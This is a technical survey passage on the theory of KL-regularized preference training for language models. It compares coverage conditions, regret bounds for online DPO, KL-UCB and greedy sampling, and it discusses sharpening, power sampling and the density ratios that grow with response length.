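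The first stage makes the reward error smaller than β on every response. The density ratios that matter in the second stage are then at most e⁴, or about 55, so poor coverage by the reference model no longer increases the number of judgments that stage needs. With β = 0.1, ε = 0.001 and D² = 100, each stage takes about 10,000 judgments, ignoring log N and constants. Raising D² to 1,000 makes the first stage ten times as long and doesn't change the second.

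Coverage can still account for most of the total. If two candidate reward functions disagree only about a one-in-a-million behavior, D² is at least a million, and at β = 0.1 the first stage takes about 100 million judgments. The improvement also depends on how one measures coverage. When Zhao and colleagues use the largest density ratio among policies close to the reference model in KL divergence, their bound multiplies that ratio by 1/(βε). They leave open whether the ratio and 1/(βε) could be separated in that case too.

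### Optimism without a coverage condition

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes the coverage condition with KL-UCB, an algorithm that explores deliberately. KL-UCB receives numerical rewards and adds a bonus to each response's estimated reward, then samples from the Gibbs policy for the increased estimates. The bonus is larger when the candidate reward functions that fit past data disagree more about the response.

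Over T rounds, the total shortfall, or regret, is at most about d_E·log(NT/δ)/β, where δ is again the chance of failure. Here d_E is the eluder dimension, which measures how much an estimate that fits all the data so far can keep erring on new responses. For rewards linear in d features, it is about d·log T. The regret therefore grows only logarithmically, whereas earlier guarantees grew as √T.

Optimism matters at one step of the proof. The bound on the shortfall averages the squared reward error over a policy partway between the learner's and the optimum, which the learner doesn't sample from. If the reward estimate is too high on every response, this average is no larger than a corresponding average over the learner's own responses. The learner's data are then enough to bound the shortfall without a density ratio.

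The eluder dimension can still be very large. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied K responses whose rewards give no information about one another. Over T rounds, KL-UCB's regret is about K·log²T/β, and in the worst case every algorithm's regret is at least about K·log T/β. These logarithmic rates begin only after roughly K/β² rounds. Before that, regret grows as √(KT), as it would without a KL penalty. With 1,000 responses, the switch comes after about 100,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 10 million at β = 0.01.

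### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues dropped the bonus. In each round of their algorithm, the current policy gives one response and the reference model gives another. The learner fits a reward to all the comparisons by maximum likelihood and uses the Gibbs policy for that estimate in the next round. They call this greedy sampling because the learner uses its estimate without adjusting for uncertainty.

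Fitting a reward in this way and taking its Gibbs policy is equivalent to minimizing the DPO loss, so the algorithm is XPO without its exploration term.

The regret bound is again logarithmic in T and proportional to the eluder dimension, but it now contains a factor exponential in 1/β. In simulations with six responses and β = 1, greedy sampling's regret grew at about the same rate as optimistic methods' regret and ended slightly higher. But e^(1/β) is only about 2.7 at β = 1, so these simulations don't test the small values of β at which the factor matters.

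Wang and colleagues then removed the eluder dimension. For both numerical rewards and Bradley–Terry comparisons, they bound the regret of greedy sampling by a constant times

(1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ).

The proof for numerical rewards has three steps.

1. The shortfall in round t is at most S_t/β, where S_t is the mean squared error of the current reward estimate, averaged over a Gibbs policy partway between the learner's and the optimum.
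2. Because the estimate fits the past data, its squared errors on the responses of all t − 1 earlier policies add up to at most about log(NT/δ). Every Gibbs policy is within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference model, so any two are within e^(2/β) of each other. S_t is therefore at most e^(2/β) times the error under each earlier policy. Averaging over those policies gives about e^(2/β)·log(NT/δ)/(t − 1).
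3. Adding 1/(t − 1) over all rounds gives about log T.

The second step replaces exploration. Every earlier policy gave some probability to every response a later policy might favor, so old data always count as evidence about new policies. At β = 0.1, e^(2/β) is about 4.9 × 10⁸, so in the worst case an old judgment may count in the proof for only about 1/490,000,000 as much as a new one.

### Where coverage went

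In this bound, e^(2/β) is the worst coverage that the penalty allows, so coverage doesn't appear as a separate term. The exponent is 2/β rather than 1/β because a mistaken estimate can lower a good response's probability by a factor of up to e^(1/β) relative to the reference model, while the policy that the learner needs may raise it by the same factor. That step of the proof uses the penalty only to limit these factors, so if the actual density ratios between these policies were at most 1,000, 1,000 could replace e^(2/β).

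The worst-case bound is too weak to be useful at the values of β that developers choose. The average shortfall per round cannot exceed 2, and at β = 0.1 the bound falls below 2 only after trillions of rounds. At β = 1, e^(2/β) is only 7.4.

General preferences make the factor larger. Wang and colleagues traced the constants in Wu and colleagues' proof and found a term of e^(9/β)/β³, which is about 10^42 at β = 0.1. Their own analysis reduces the factor to e^(3/β)/β (about 10^14) without the eluder dimension and to e^(1/β)/β (about 220,000) with it.

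They conclude that explicit exploration has the better guarantee when the penalty is weak. For numerical rewards, the greedy method's bound is smaller than KL-UCB's when e^(2/β)·log T is less than the eluder dimension. If rewards are linear in d features, this requires e^(2/β) to be less than about d. With 4,096 features, β must exceed about 0.24, which is a heavier penalty than preference training usually uses.

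An experiment with three prompts, three responses to each and five candidate reward functions showed the same pattern. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than KL-UCB under strong and moderate penalties, but KL-UCB had lower regret under weak ones. As the penalty weakens, the greedy policy concentrates on the response with the highest estimated reward and may stay on a poor one, while KL-UCB keeps trying responses whose rewards are still uncertain.

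In these proofs, the penalty's curvature makes the shortfall depend on squared errors, and its limit on density ratios keeps past samples relevant. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) shows that the fast rate needs only the curvature, since it also holds for other strongly convex penalties. But the paper's guarantee for greedy sampling then assumes that the features are diverse enough, which is another coverage condition.

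### Coverage can improve during training

The greedy bound allows for the worst density ratio in every round, even though the sampling policy changes during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tracks how coverage changes from one round to the next. It studies on-policy DPO, a version of online DPO that samples n pairs at a time and fits only the latest batch. The reference model in the loss stays the same throughout.

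Their policies are linear softmax policies, like those that Foster and colleagues studied, except that the parameter vector θ now includes the factor 1/β that multiplies the reward. The optimal policy has parameter vector θ*, and the starting model's parameter vector is at most a distance R from θ*. For bounded rewards, R is about 1/β.

Kim and colleagues measure coverage by the variance of the features. A policy covers π* well if its responses vary enough in every direction in which the responses of π* vary. C(r) is the worst coverage of π* by any policy within distance r of θ*. It equals 1 at r = 0 and is never more than e^(2r), though it can be much smaller. After each batch, the learner knows that θ* lies within some radius of its estimate. Apart from constants and factors that depend on the features, the next radius is

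√(C(r)/n).

A smaller radius means better coverage, which makes the next radius smaller. The table applies this rule to the worst case, C(r) = e^(2r), starting from a radius of 3 and using 200 comparisons per round.

| Round | Radius before | C(r) | Radius after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 403 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 17 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.8 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 1.2 | 0.078 |

By the fourth round, coverage is nearly perfect and only the batch size limits accuracy. After the same 800 comparisons, an offline learner would still have a coverage of 403 and a radius of 0.71, and it would need about 67,000 comparisons to reach a radius of 0.078. With batches of 40, however, the online learner's first radius would be 3.2, which is no smaller than 3, so the bound would never start to shrink.

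The theorem has the same threshold. Write C for C(R), the coverage at the starting distance. To estimate θ* to within ε, an offline learner needs about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs batches of at least about C comparisons and a total of roughly the larger of C·log(R/ε) and R²/ε². Kim and colleagues emphasize the logarithmic term, which reflects poor coverage, but the other term is larger at high accuracy. With C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.01, offline learning needs about 100 million comparisons and on-policy DPO needs about a million, while the coverage term is about 69,000.

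This is consistent with the fast rates above. The shortfall in the penalized score is at most βε², so when R is about 1/β, reaching a shortfall of s takes about 1/(βs) comparisons, plus those needed for coverage. The two-stage algorithm of Zhao and colleagues is an early example of the same principle, since it uses one batch to reach a policy with good coverage and a second to refine it.

Both offline and online learners have to get through the first C comparisons. Kim and colleagues call this inevitable when sampling starts from the reference model, citing the lower bound by Xie and colleagues. That lower bound concerns how long a learner waits for a useful response, whereas Kim and colleagues' offline bound concerns how quickly the learner improves afterward. In the hard case for the offline bound, the optimal policy gives d responses about equally often, while the reference model gives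 one of them about e^R times as often as each of the others. An offline learner keeps seeing mostly that one response, but an online learner soon samples the others too.

### What the theorem assumes

The analysis assumes that the linear class contains π*, that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and that rewards are bounded. It also assumes that coverage improves steadily as the policy approaches the optimum. This last condition is mild because the bound e^(2r) always satisfies it.

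A more restrictive assumption is that the features of the optimal policy's responses have variance of at least λ in every direction. The required batch grows as 1/λ. When the optimal policy almost always gives one response, λ is tiny, because nearly all on-policy pairs compare that response with itself. In the two-response problem at β = 0.01, π* gives the worse response with probability 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so λ is no larger than that. The theorem therefore suits open-ended tasks with many good answers better than questions with one good answer and a light penalty.

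Batches can differ in size. In the example above, halving the radius takes a batch of 4·e^(2r)/r², which is 179 at a radius of 3, 30 at a radius of 1, and about 1,800 at 0.05. Kim and colleagues show that if coverage gets worse quickly enough with distance, a learner can start with a large batch, shrink the next ones and finish with a single large one. The number of rounds then doesn't depend on the final accuracy.

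### A design that needs only two rounds

The same paper gives a version of the algorithm that avoids both C and λ. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which the learner computes from the features before training. This distribution is a G-optimal design, a standard tool for choosing experiments. It selects prompts and responses that keep the largest prediction error over all possible responses small.

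The designed half of the first batch makes the estimate accurate enough everywhere for the new policy to cover the optimum well. The on-policy half of the second batch can then refine the estimate. When ε is small, two batches of about d·R²/ε² comparisons are enough to reach error ε, measured in the directions in which the optimal policy's responses vary.

Half of this data comes from deliberate exploration, in which the learner chooses responses for the information they would provide. The method also needs a separate design for every prompt, computed over every possible response, which is infeasible with 10^470 responses. The design could include responses that the reference model hardly ever gives, and the guarantee does not include the draws needed to find them.

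### Experiments with on-policy DPO

Kim and colleagues trained a Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with β = 0.1. On-policy DPO generated and labeled new responses in each of five rounds, while the offline version trained for five passes over the first round's data. Averaged over five runs, the win rate and reward of on-policy DPO both rose substantially. The offline version leveled off early and got worse after the first pass.

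They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on general chat at β = 0.05. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 started at 32.0 percent. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8, then 43.2, then 45.4 percent, while three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3 percent. A variant trained on the reward model's estimated win probabilities instead of its choices reached 44.0 percent on-policy and 36.5 percent offline.

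The gains shrank from 7.9 points to 3.3 and then 2.3, which is consistent with fast convergence, but many training methods show diminishing returns. In the summarization experiment, the on-policy run also received five times as many labeled pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better coverage from that of more feedback. Neither experiment measured coverage. A direct test would give both learners the same number of judgments and vary how rare good responses were at the start.

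### Comparing the bounds

The table gives the number of rounds or comparisons in each result, leaving out constants and most logarithms. ε is the shortfall in the penalized score. The last column applies each result to the two-response problem at β = 0.01, where the better response has a reference probability of about one in 268,000.

| Learner | Feedback needed | Key quantity in the two-response problem |
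|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, worst case (Xie and colleagues) | At least ½·e^(1/(8β)) | 134,000 rounds |
| XPO (Xie and colleagues) | C_cov(Π)/ε² | C_cov(Π) is at most 2 |
| KL-UCB (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) | d_E/(βε) | d_E grows only as log T |
| Two-stage sampling (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) | D²/β² + 1/(βε) | D² is about 10⁵, so D²/β² is about 10⁹ |
| Greedy sampling (Wang and colleagues) | e^(2/β)/(βε) | e^(2/β) is about 10^87 |
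| On-policy DPO (Kim and colleagues) | (C·log(1/ε) + 1/(βε))/λ | 1/λ is about 10^16 |

XPO and KL-UCB actively sample the neglected response, so the lower bound doesn't apply to them and they can succeed in far fewer than 134,000 rounds. The other three methods in the table sample passively, but their guarantees all allow for far more than 134,000 rounds on this problem, so none contradicts the lower bound.

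Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs a factor exponential in 1/β. The two-response problem suggests that it does, because greedy sampling can get stuck there just as online DPO does. If the common response is worth 0 instead of ½, the better one can have a reference probability as low as e^(−0.9/β) and still have a penalized score of about 0.1. A greedy learner that stays with the reference model when the data don't distinguish the candidates would wait about ½·e^(0.9/β) rounds to see the better response. That is about 4,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 6 × 10^38 at β = 0.01. The proven bound's factor of 4.9 × 10⁸ at β = 0.1 may therefore be far too pessimistic.

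## The view that post-training sharpens what the model already knows

The learners described so far all get their information from a judge, but language models can also improve by training on their own assessments of their own responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) formalized this process, which they call sharpening, in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. Models are often better at recognizing a good response than at producing one, so training without outside feedback can make their existing information easier to use, although it can't add any. If preference training works in much the same way, the reference model limits it by supplying both the responses and much of the judgment about them.

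### A model as its own judge

A self-reward is a score for a response, computed using only the base model. It could be the probability the model assigns to the response, the share of the model's other samples that reach the same answer, or the grade the model gives the response when prompted to grade it. Sharpening moves probability toward responses with a high self-reward, which helps only if those responses also tend to be better.

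The theory uses the simplest self-reward, log π_base(y|x). A model can easily compute this number for a given response, but finding the response with the highest value is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm always does it quickly. Putting this self-reward into the Gibbs formula gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(log π_base(y|x)/β) = π_base(y|x)^(1 + 1/β).

The optimal policy therefore raises the base model's probabilities to a power and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 0.5 the power is 3, so the cubed probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16.

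| β | Power | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |

Sharpening never changes how the responses rank by probability. If B were the correct response, sharpening at β = 0.5 would cut accuracy from 30 to 17 percent. In the example at the start, where the reference model gave the best response only 1 percent of the time, the same sharpening would reduce that rate to about one in 730,000.

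### Two ways to sharpen

SFT-Sharpening, named after supervised fine-tuning, draws N responses to each prompt and trains the model to imitate the one with the highest self-reward. In the example above, the best of five draws is A 97 percent of the time, so the trained model would almost always answer A on its first try.

RLHF-Sharpening maximizes the usual penalized objective, with the self-reward in place of a judge's reward. Its basic version draws two responses to each prompt and uses a loss related to DPO's to make the difference in β log(π/π_base) between them match the difference in their self-rewards. When the two most likely responses are nearly tied, the learner must optimize very precisely to separate them. With probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, for example, their self-rewards differ by only 0.03. The guarantee therefore assumes that the top response is more likely than every other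 by a fixed factor. SFT-Sharpening doesn't need this assumption, because it keeps the more likely response however small the difference.

### Coverage in the guarantees

Neither method can favor a response it never draws. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the expected number of draws from the base model until its most likely response, y*, appears. This is 1/π_base(y*|x), averaged over prompts. They write it as C_cov, which makes it the third quantity with that symbol. It is 2 in the example and equals the number of possible responses in the worst case.

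The goal is a model that gives y* with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Any δ below ½ is good enough in practice, because greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, always produces a response that has more than half the total probability. Ignoring constants and factors that depend on δ, SFT-Sharpening needs about C_cov/ε draws for each of log|Π|/ε prompts. With C_cov = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 draws per prompt. Some prompts may be much harder than average, but because C_cov is an average over prompts, y* can be rarer than one in 1,000 on at most a tenth of all prompts.

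The lower bound has the same form. In the worst case, an algorithm that learns about the base model only by drawing responses and seeing their probabilities needs a number of draws proportional to C_cov/ε². Drawing more responses for harder prompts reduces the 1/ε² to 1/ε, but the number of draws still depends on C_cov.

Deliberate exploration can remove the dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues applied a modified version of XPO to the self-reward and proved a bound with no coverage term. For linear softmax policies with d features, the number of queries grows polynomially in d, although C_cov can be exponential in d. The learner avoids the lower bound by using the structure of the policy class and the responses it has drawn to infer how likely other responses are.

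This result assumes that the learner knows the feature map in advance. It is therefore compatible with the later proof by Foster and colleagues that the number of draws must grow with coverage, which applies to a learner that sees a response's features only after drawing it. XPO's bound also leaves out the computation needed to minimize its objective.

### Experiments with self-reward

Huang and colleagues tested likelihood as a self-reward on seven models and six tasks covering mathematics, logic and college science. The models came from the Phi, Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5 families and were already instruction-tuned, so "base model" here means only the model before sharpening. For each problem, they drew 50 responses and kept the one the model considered most likely. This beat a single ordinary sample for every model on every task. The results against greedy decoding were mixed, though every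 model improved on at least one task and every task had at least one model that improved.

Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 draws. More draws sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was too weak for its likelihoods to be informative or because the likeliest responses were short and skipped the reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by length, or taking a majority vote over final answers, generally worked better. With 50 draws, almost every problem got at least one correct answer. On tasks with two or four possible answers, this is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because guessing would do the same.

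They then ran SFT-Sharpening on four pairs of models and tasks where best-of-50 had looked promising. Relative to greedy decoding, Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19 percent on MATH, 12 percent on a logic task and 2 percent on grade-school arithmetic. Mistral-7B's rose by 9 percent on MATH, with an uncertainty of nearly 6. These figures use the best checkpoint from each run, so they probably overstate the method's gains a little.

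### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a model, a good enough sampler should get similar results from the base model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to sample directly from the power distribution π_base^α with α = 4, which is the optimum for the log-probability self-reward at β = 1/3.

Lowering the sampling temperature is a common way to make a model favor likely text, but the result differs from the power distribution because it sharpens one token at a time. In an example adapted from Karan and Du, a model writes the two-token response "ab" with probability 0.44 and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.28 each, so it starts with "b" 56 percent of the time. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the first token and starts with "b" 62 percent of the time. The power distribution squares the probabilities of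 whole responses, which gives 0.194 for "ab" and 0.157 for the other two together. It therefore starts with "a" 55 percent of the time, because the most likely response starts with "a".

Sampling exactly from the power distribution would require summing over all possible responses. Karan and Du's algorithm approximates it by generating text in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, the algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, regenerates everything after that point, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the base model assigns to the old and new versions. It makes ten such attempts per block and generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

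| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 7.1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 5.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 8.6 |
| GRPO trained on mathematics | 74.0 | 56.1 | 7.6 |

Low temperature alone accounts for 13 of the 21 points that power sampling gained on MATH500. The AlpacaEval results don't show that sampling can replace preference training, because they compare sampling with a model trained only on mathematics.

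Later work disputes both the explanation and the generality of these results. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that practical samplers don't reach the power distribution. In a faster method that runs 64 candidate responses in parallel, the effective number of candidates fell to about 8 within 64 tokens. A simple best-of-N procedure that periodically kept the likeliest partial responses reproduced most of the gains. A model trained to match the power distribution much more closely beat low-temperature sampling only if the starting model was already fairly good at the task.

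The gap is larger on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a GRPO-trained version on competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. The base model scored 10.0 and 9.6 percent with ordinary sampling and 9.6 and 13.8 percent with power sampling, while the trained model scored 23.1 and 22.9 percent. Responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, and power sampling nearly doubled the share that ended without an answer, so a better sampler might score somewhat higher.

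### What an outside judge adds

Preference training differs from pure sharpening because the judge can favor a response to which the model assigns a low probability. In the example with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, suppose a judge gives B a reward of 1 and the others 0. At β = 0.5, preference training raises B's probability from 30 to 76 percent, whereas sharpening reduced it to 17 percent.

The reference model's odds still affect the optimal policy, however. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) warns that when those odds are extreme, the optimal policy can almost entirely drop the less likely response. Suppose the reference model gives one response 99 percent of the time and 60 percent of judges prefer the other. The optimal policy gives the preferred response only 1.5 percent of the time at β = 1, and 37 percent of the time at β = 0.1.

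*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) separated the two influences by running the same training procedure with different rewards. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solved 58 percent of MATH500 problems. Rewarding responses for their log-probability under the original model raised accuracy to 63.5 percent at the best checkpoint, but accuracy then collapsed to 19.6 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 67 percent, where it stayed.

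The self-reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the problem was the objective rather than the optimizer. Every extra token lowers a response's log-probability, so the most likely responses tend to be very short. When Mittal and colleagues computed the self-reward over a fixed length, so that stopping early did not raise it, the final accuracy was 60 percent. Sharpening can therefore help most when it is incomplete. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall across many kinds of self-reward. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched its correctness.

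Preference training may nevertheless contain some sharpening, because judges like familiar text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research that names this bias as a root cause of the loss of variety in trained models. If a judge's reward includes an extra c·log π_ref(y|x), the optimum becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + c/β) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where r is the rest of the reward. With c = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the judge's taste for the familiar squares the reference probabilities before the quality of the response has any effect. A rare response then needs a larger advantage in quality than the earlier adoption threshold implies.

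The evidence on when variety disappears is mixed. The same paper cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety but DPO reduced it so much that 40 to 79 percent of questions on one benchmark got only one distinct answer. But *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites work in which models asked to make a random choice became more repetitive at every stage of post-training. If the loss begins before anyone compares responses, the judge's preferences can't fully explain it.

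### Comparing models token by token

Comparing the base and trained models' next-token predictions also shows what training changes. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 queries. At each position in the answers, they gave the base model the text so far and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. That token ranked first 77.7 percent of the time and in the top three 92.2 percent of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic or safety-related, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of refusals, and the two models' predictions matched more often later in the response.

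"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" concludes that the knowledge in a tuned model's answers comes mostly from pretraining. It tests this by giving untuned models a prompt with a general instruction and three carefully written examples. On the paper's benchmark of 1,000 instructions, the prompted models matched or beat the fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B.

The base model can agree with the chat model on most tokens and still rarely produce the whole response. In the comparison, the base model always continues text the chat model has written. If it gave the chat model's token a probability of only 1 percent at 8 positions out of 100, it would write the full response at most once in 10^16 tries. The prompting result is also compatible with poor coverage, because the examples change the distribution the model samples from.

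Zhang and colleagues measured how much the few differing tokens matter. On 120 AIME problems, GRPO raised accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4 percent of positions. This raised accuracy to 18.4 percent, achieving about 90 percent of the gain from training. Starting every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone raised accuracy to 13.2 percent.

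The later substitutions mattered more than the opening. Their effect didn't come just from making the model more decisive, since using the base model's own first choice at the same positions gave only 14.7 percent. The substitutions also nearly doubled the length of the responses, from about 3,200 to 6,200 tokens. A few tokens can thus redirect a line of reasoning, so a change to a small share of tokens isn't necessarily superficial. These results concern training with checkable answers, and preference training may change different tokens.

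### Elicitation

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, informally describes post-training as extracting and amplifying useful behaviors that the model already learned in pretraining. It compares the base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis and engine, which a team keeps all season while it makes large gains from aerodynamics and other changes. As an example, the essay says that better post-training raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct, an open model, from 35 to 48 with most of the pretraining unchanged.

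The essay rejects the stronger "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that alignment mainly teaches a model which style and format to use. That hypothesis came from a 2023 experiment in which about 1,000 examples produced a good chat model. The essay objects that style easily affects scores on chat-quality benchmarks, and that reinforcement learning can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on hard problems. It also acknowledges the rival view that post-training teaches new skills, supported by mathematics datasets where performance kept improving up to 14 million examples. However, it is hard to tell whether a skill was absent from pretraining.

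The claim that post-training elicits latent behaviors is weaker than the claim that it sharpens the model in the formal sense. A behavior can be latent even if the model almost never produces it and scores it low when it does. Sharpening would suppress such a behavior, even though a judge could reward it once it appeared. Evidence that a capability was latent therefore doesn't show that training could find it efficiently.

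### Simple verifiers

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, offer a different explanation of why online training works. They study the older RLHF recipe, in which a reward model trained on existing comparisons scores the policy's new responses, so those responses add no new information about human preferences. They prove that if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards, and optimization is perfect, this recipe produces the same policy as offline DPO. This is true whatever the coverage or the size of the dataset.

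In practice, online and offline training give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using both online and offline DPO. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post and trained on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. Its win rate was roughly 10 to 12 points higher than the offline version's, even though both relied on the same human comparisons.

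Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple reward function takes less data to learn, even when the reward model and the policy are networks of the same size. After fitting a simple reward, reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are optimal for rewards of that kind. Offline DPO searches the full set of policies, so it needs more data to pick a good one. As in sharpening, training benefits because checking is easier than generating, but here the checker learns from human comparisons rather than using the base model's likelihoods.

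Several results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose among summaries almost as well as one of the same size, which suggests that the judging task is simple. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from having more samples. If the account is right, online training should also lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to about one point. It vanished when the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, because a judge would have to know that summary and could then copy it out.

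The result of the two-word test could also have occurred because a fixed dataset covers two-word summaries much better than long ones. The ROUGE-L test is stronger evidence because it kept summaries at their usual length. Neither test varied how often the starting model produced good summaries.

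## How density ratios grow with the length of a response

A fixed dataset covers two-word summaries better than long ones because a language model writes one token at a time. The probability of a response of H tokens is therefore a product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_H|x, y₁, …, y_(H−1)).

The density ratio of a response is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If a trained model gives every token of a 200-token response 1.1 times its reference probability, the ratio for the whole response is 1.1^200, or about 1.9 × 10⁸. Small chances of error also compound, so a model that picks the intended token 99 percent of the time writes a 1,000-token response exactly as intended about 4 times in 100,000.

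When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's density ratio is at most e^(1/β), whatever the response's length. At β = 0.1, the average ratio per token (the geometric mean) is therefore at most 1.05 over 200 tokens and 1.01 over 1,000. A ratio of 1.1 on all 200 tokens is possible only if β is below about 0.052. Length therefore makes C(π*) very large only when the penalty is light or the reward grows with length. Rege uses a reward that grows with length so that a long, rare response remains worth adopting. If each token has four options and the reference model has a 1/2 chance of choosing the right one, except at the last token, where it has a 1/4 chance, the theorem at β = 0.1 uses a reward of about 3 for 41 tokens and nearly 6 for 81.

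### Strings and behaviors

These calculations treat one exact string as the goal, but most behaviors can be worded in many ways. Suppose a 1,000-token explanation has 100 places where either of two words would do. The model gives each of those words a probability of 49.5 percent, and everywhere else it gives the one acceptable token 99 percent. Any particular version then has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁵, but the 2^100 acceptable versions together have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

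Even that total assumes that any other token would ruin the explanation. If half of the remaining 1 percent of choices are harmless, the chance of a good explanation rises to 0.7 percent, and if nine-tenths are harmless, it rises to 37 percent. Calculations based on per-token probabilities therefore depend heavily on what counts as an error.

Measuring coverage over individual strings instead of whole behaviors can raise concentrability without changing C(π*). If every wording of a behavior earns the same reward, the Gibbs policy multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. Each string then has the same density ratio as the behavior as a whole, so C(π*) doesn't depend on the number of wordings. But if the policy class contains a model that always writes one particular version of the explanation, C_conc(Π) is at least 3 × 10³⁴, even though high reward doesn't require that model.

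For reasoning tasks, *The Coverage Principle* suggests measuring coverage of final answers, which adds up the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer. Chen and colleagues note that this is enough for best-of-N when only the answer matters. Their theorems concern strings, and they leave a more general "semantic" measure of coverage to future work.

### The coverage profile

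A single strange response can determine the largest density ratio, especially in long text. Chen and colleagues therefore use the coverage profile, which gives the share of a target distribution that a model covers badly. For a target π and a model π̂, it is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N],

where x is a random prompt and y is a response drawn from the target. In the three-response example from the start, with π* as the target and the reference model as π̂, Cov₂ is 68 percent, because B and C have ratios of 3.6 and 35.7. Cov₁₀ is 36 percent, and the profile is zero for any N above 35.7.

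The coverage profile determines how well best-of-N works because N draws can make up for a density ratio of roughly N. Chen and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and Cov_M is at most ½, then 2M·log(1/ε) draws are enough to come within Cov_M + ε of the target's average reward. For example, if Cov₁₀₀ is 5 percent and ε is 0.01, about 920 draws give an average reward at most 0.06 below the target's.

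They also prove that, conversely, for any model, target and N, there is a reward for which best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half of Cov_(2N). The proof uses a reward earned only by responses that the target gives at least 2N times as often as the model does. On each prompt, the chance that any of N draws from the model earns this reward is at most half the chance that one draw from the target does. This reward is built around the model's weaknesses, but on a task where many other wordings also earn the reward, best-of-N can succeed despite a poor coverage profile over strings.

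### Why low KL divergence is not enough

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, which differs from KL(π_D ‖ π̂) only by a constant, where π_D is the distribution of the training data. This KL divergence is the mean of the log density ratio over the data, and the coverage profile is the tail of the same quantity. A low mean limits the tail:

Cov_N(π_D ‖ π̂) ≤ KL(π_D ‖ π̂)/log(N/e), for N above e.

The KL divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so it tends to grow with length. Suppose it is 0.01 per token, which would be very good. For a 100-token response the total is 1, and the bound guarantees a coverage failure of at most 10 percent when N is about 60,000. For 1,000 tokens the total is 10, and the same guarantee requires N to be about 7 × 10⁴³.

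Better training can't always prevent this growth. Chen and colleagues construct a class of models with one adjustable parameter. For any method that learns a model in this class from n examples, some data distribution makes the KL divergence at least H/(4n) with probability at least ¼. The bound also can't be much tighter in general, because if a response has probability p in the data and p/N under the model, the coverage failure is p and the KL divergence is about p·log N.

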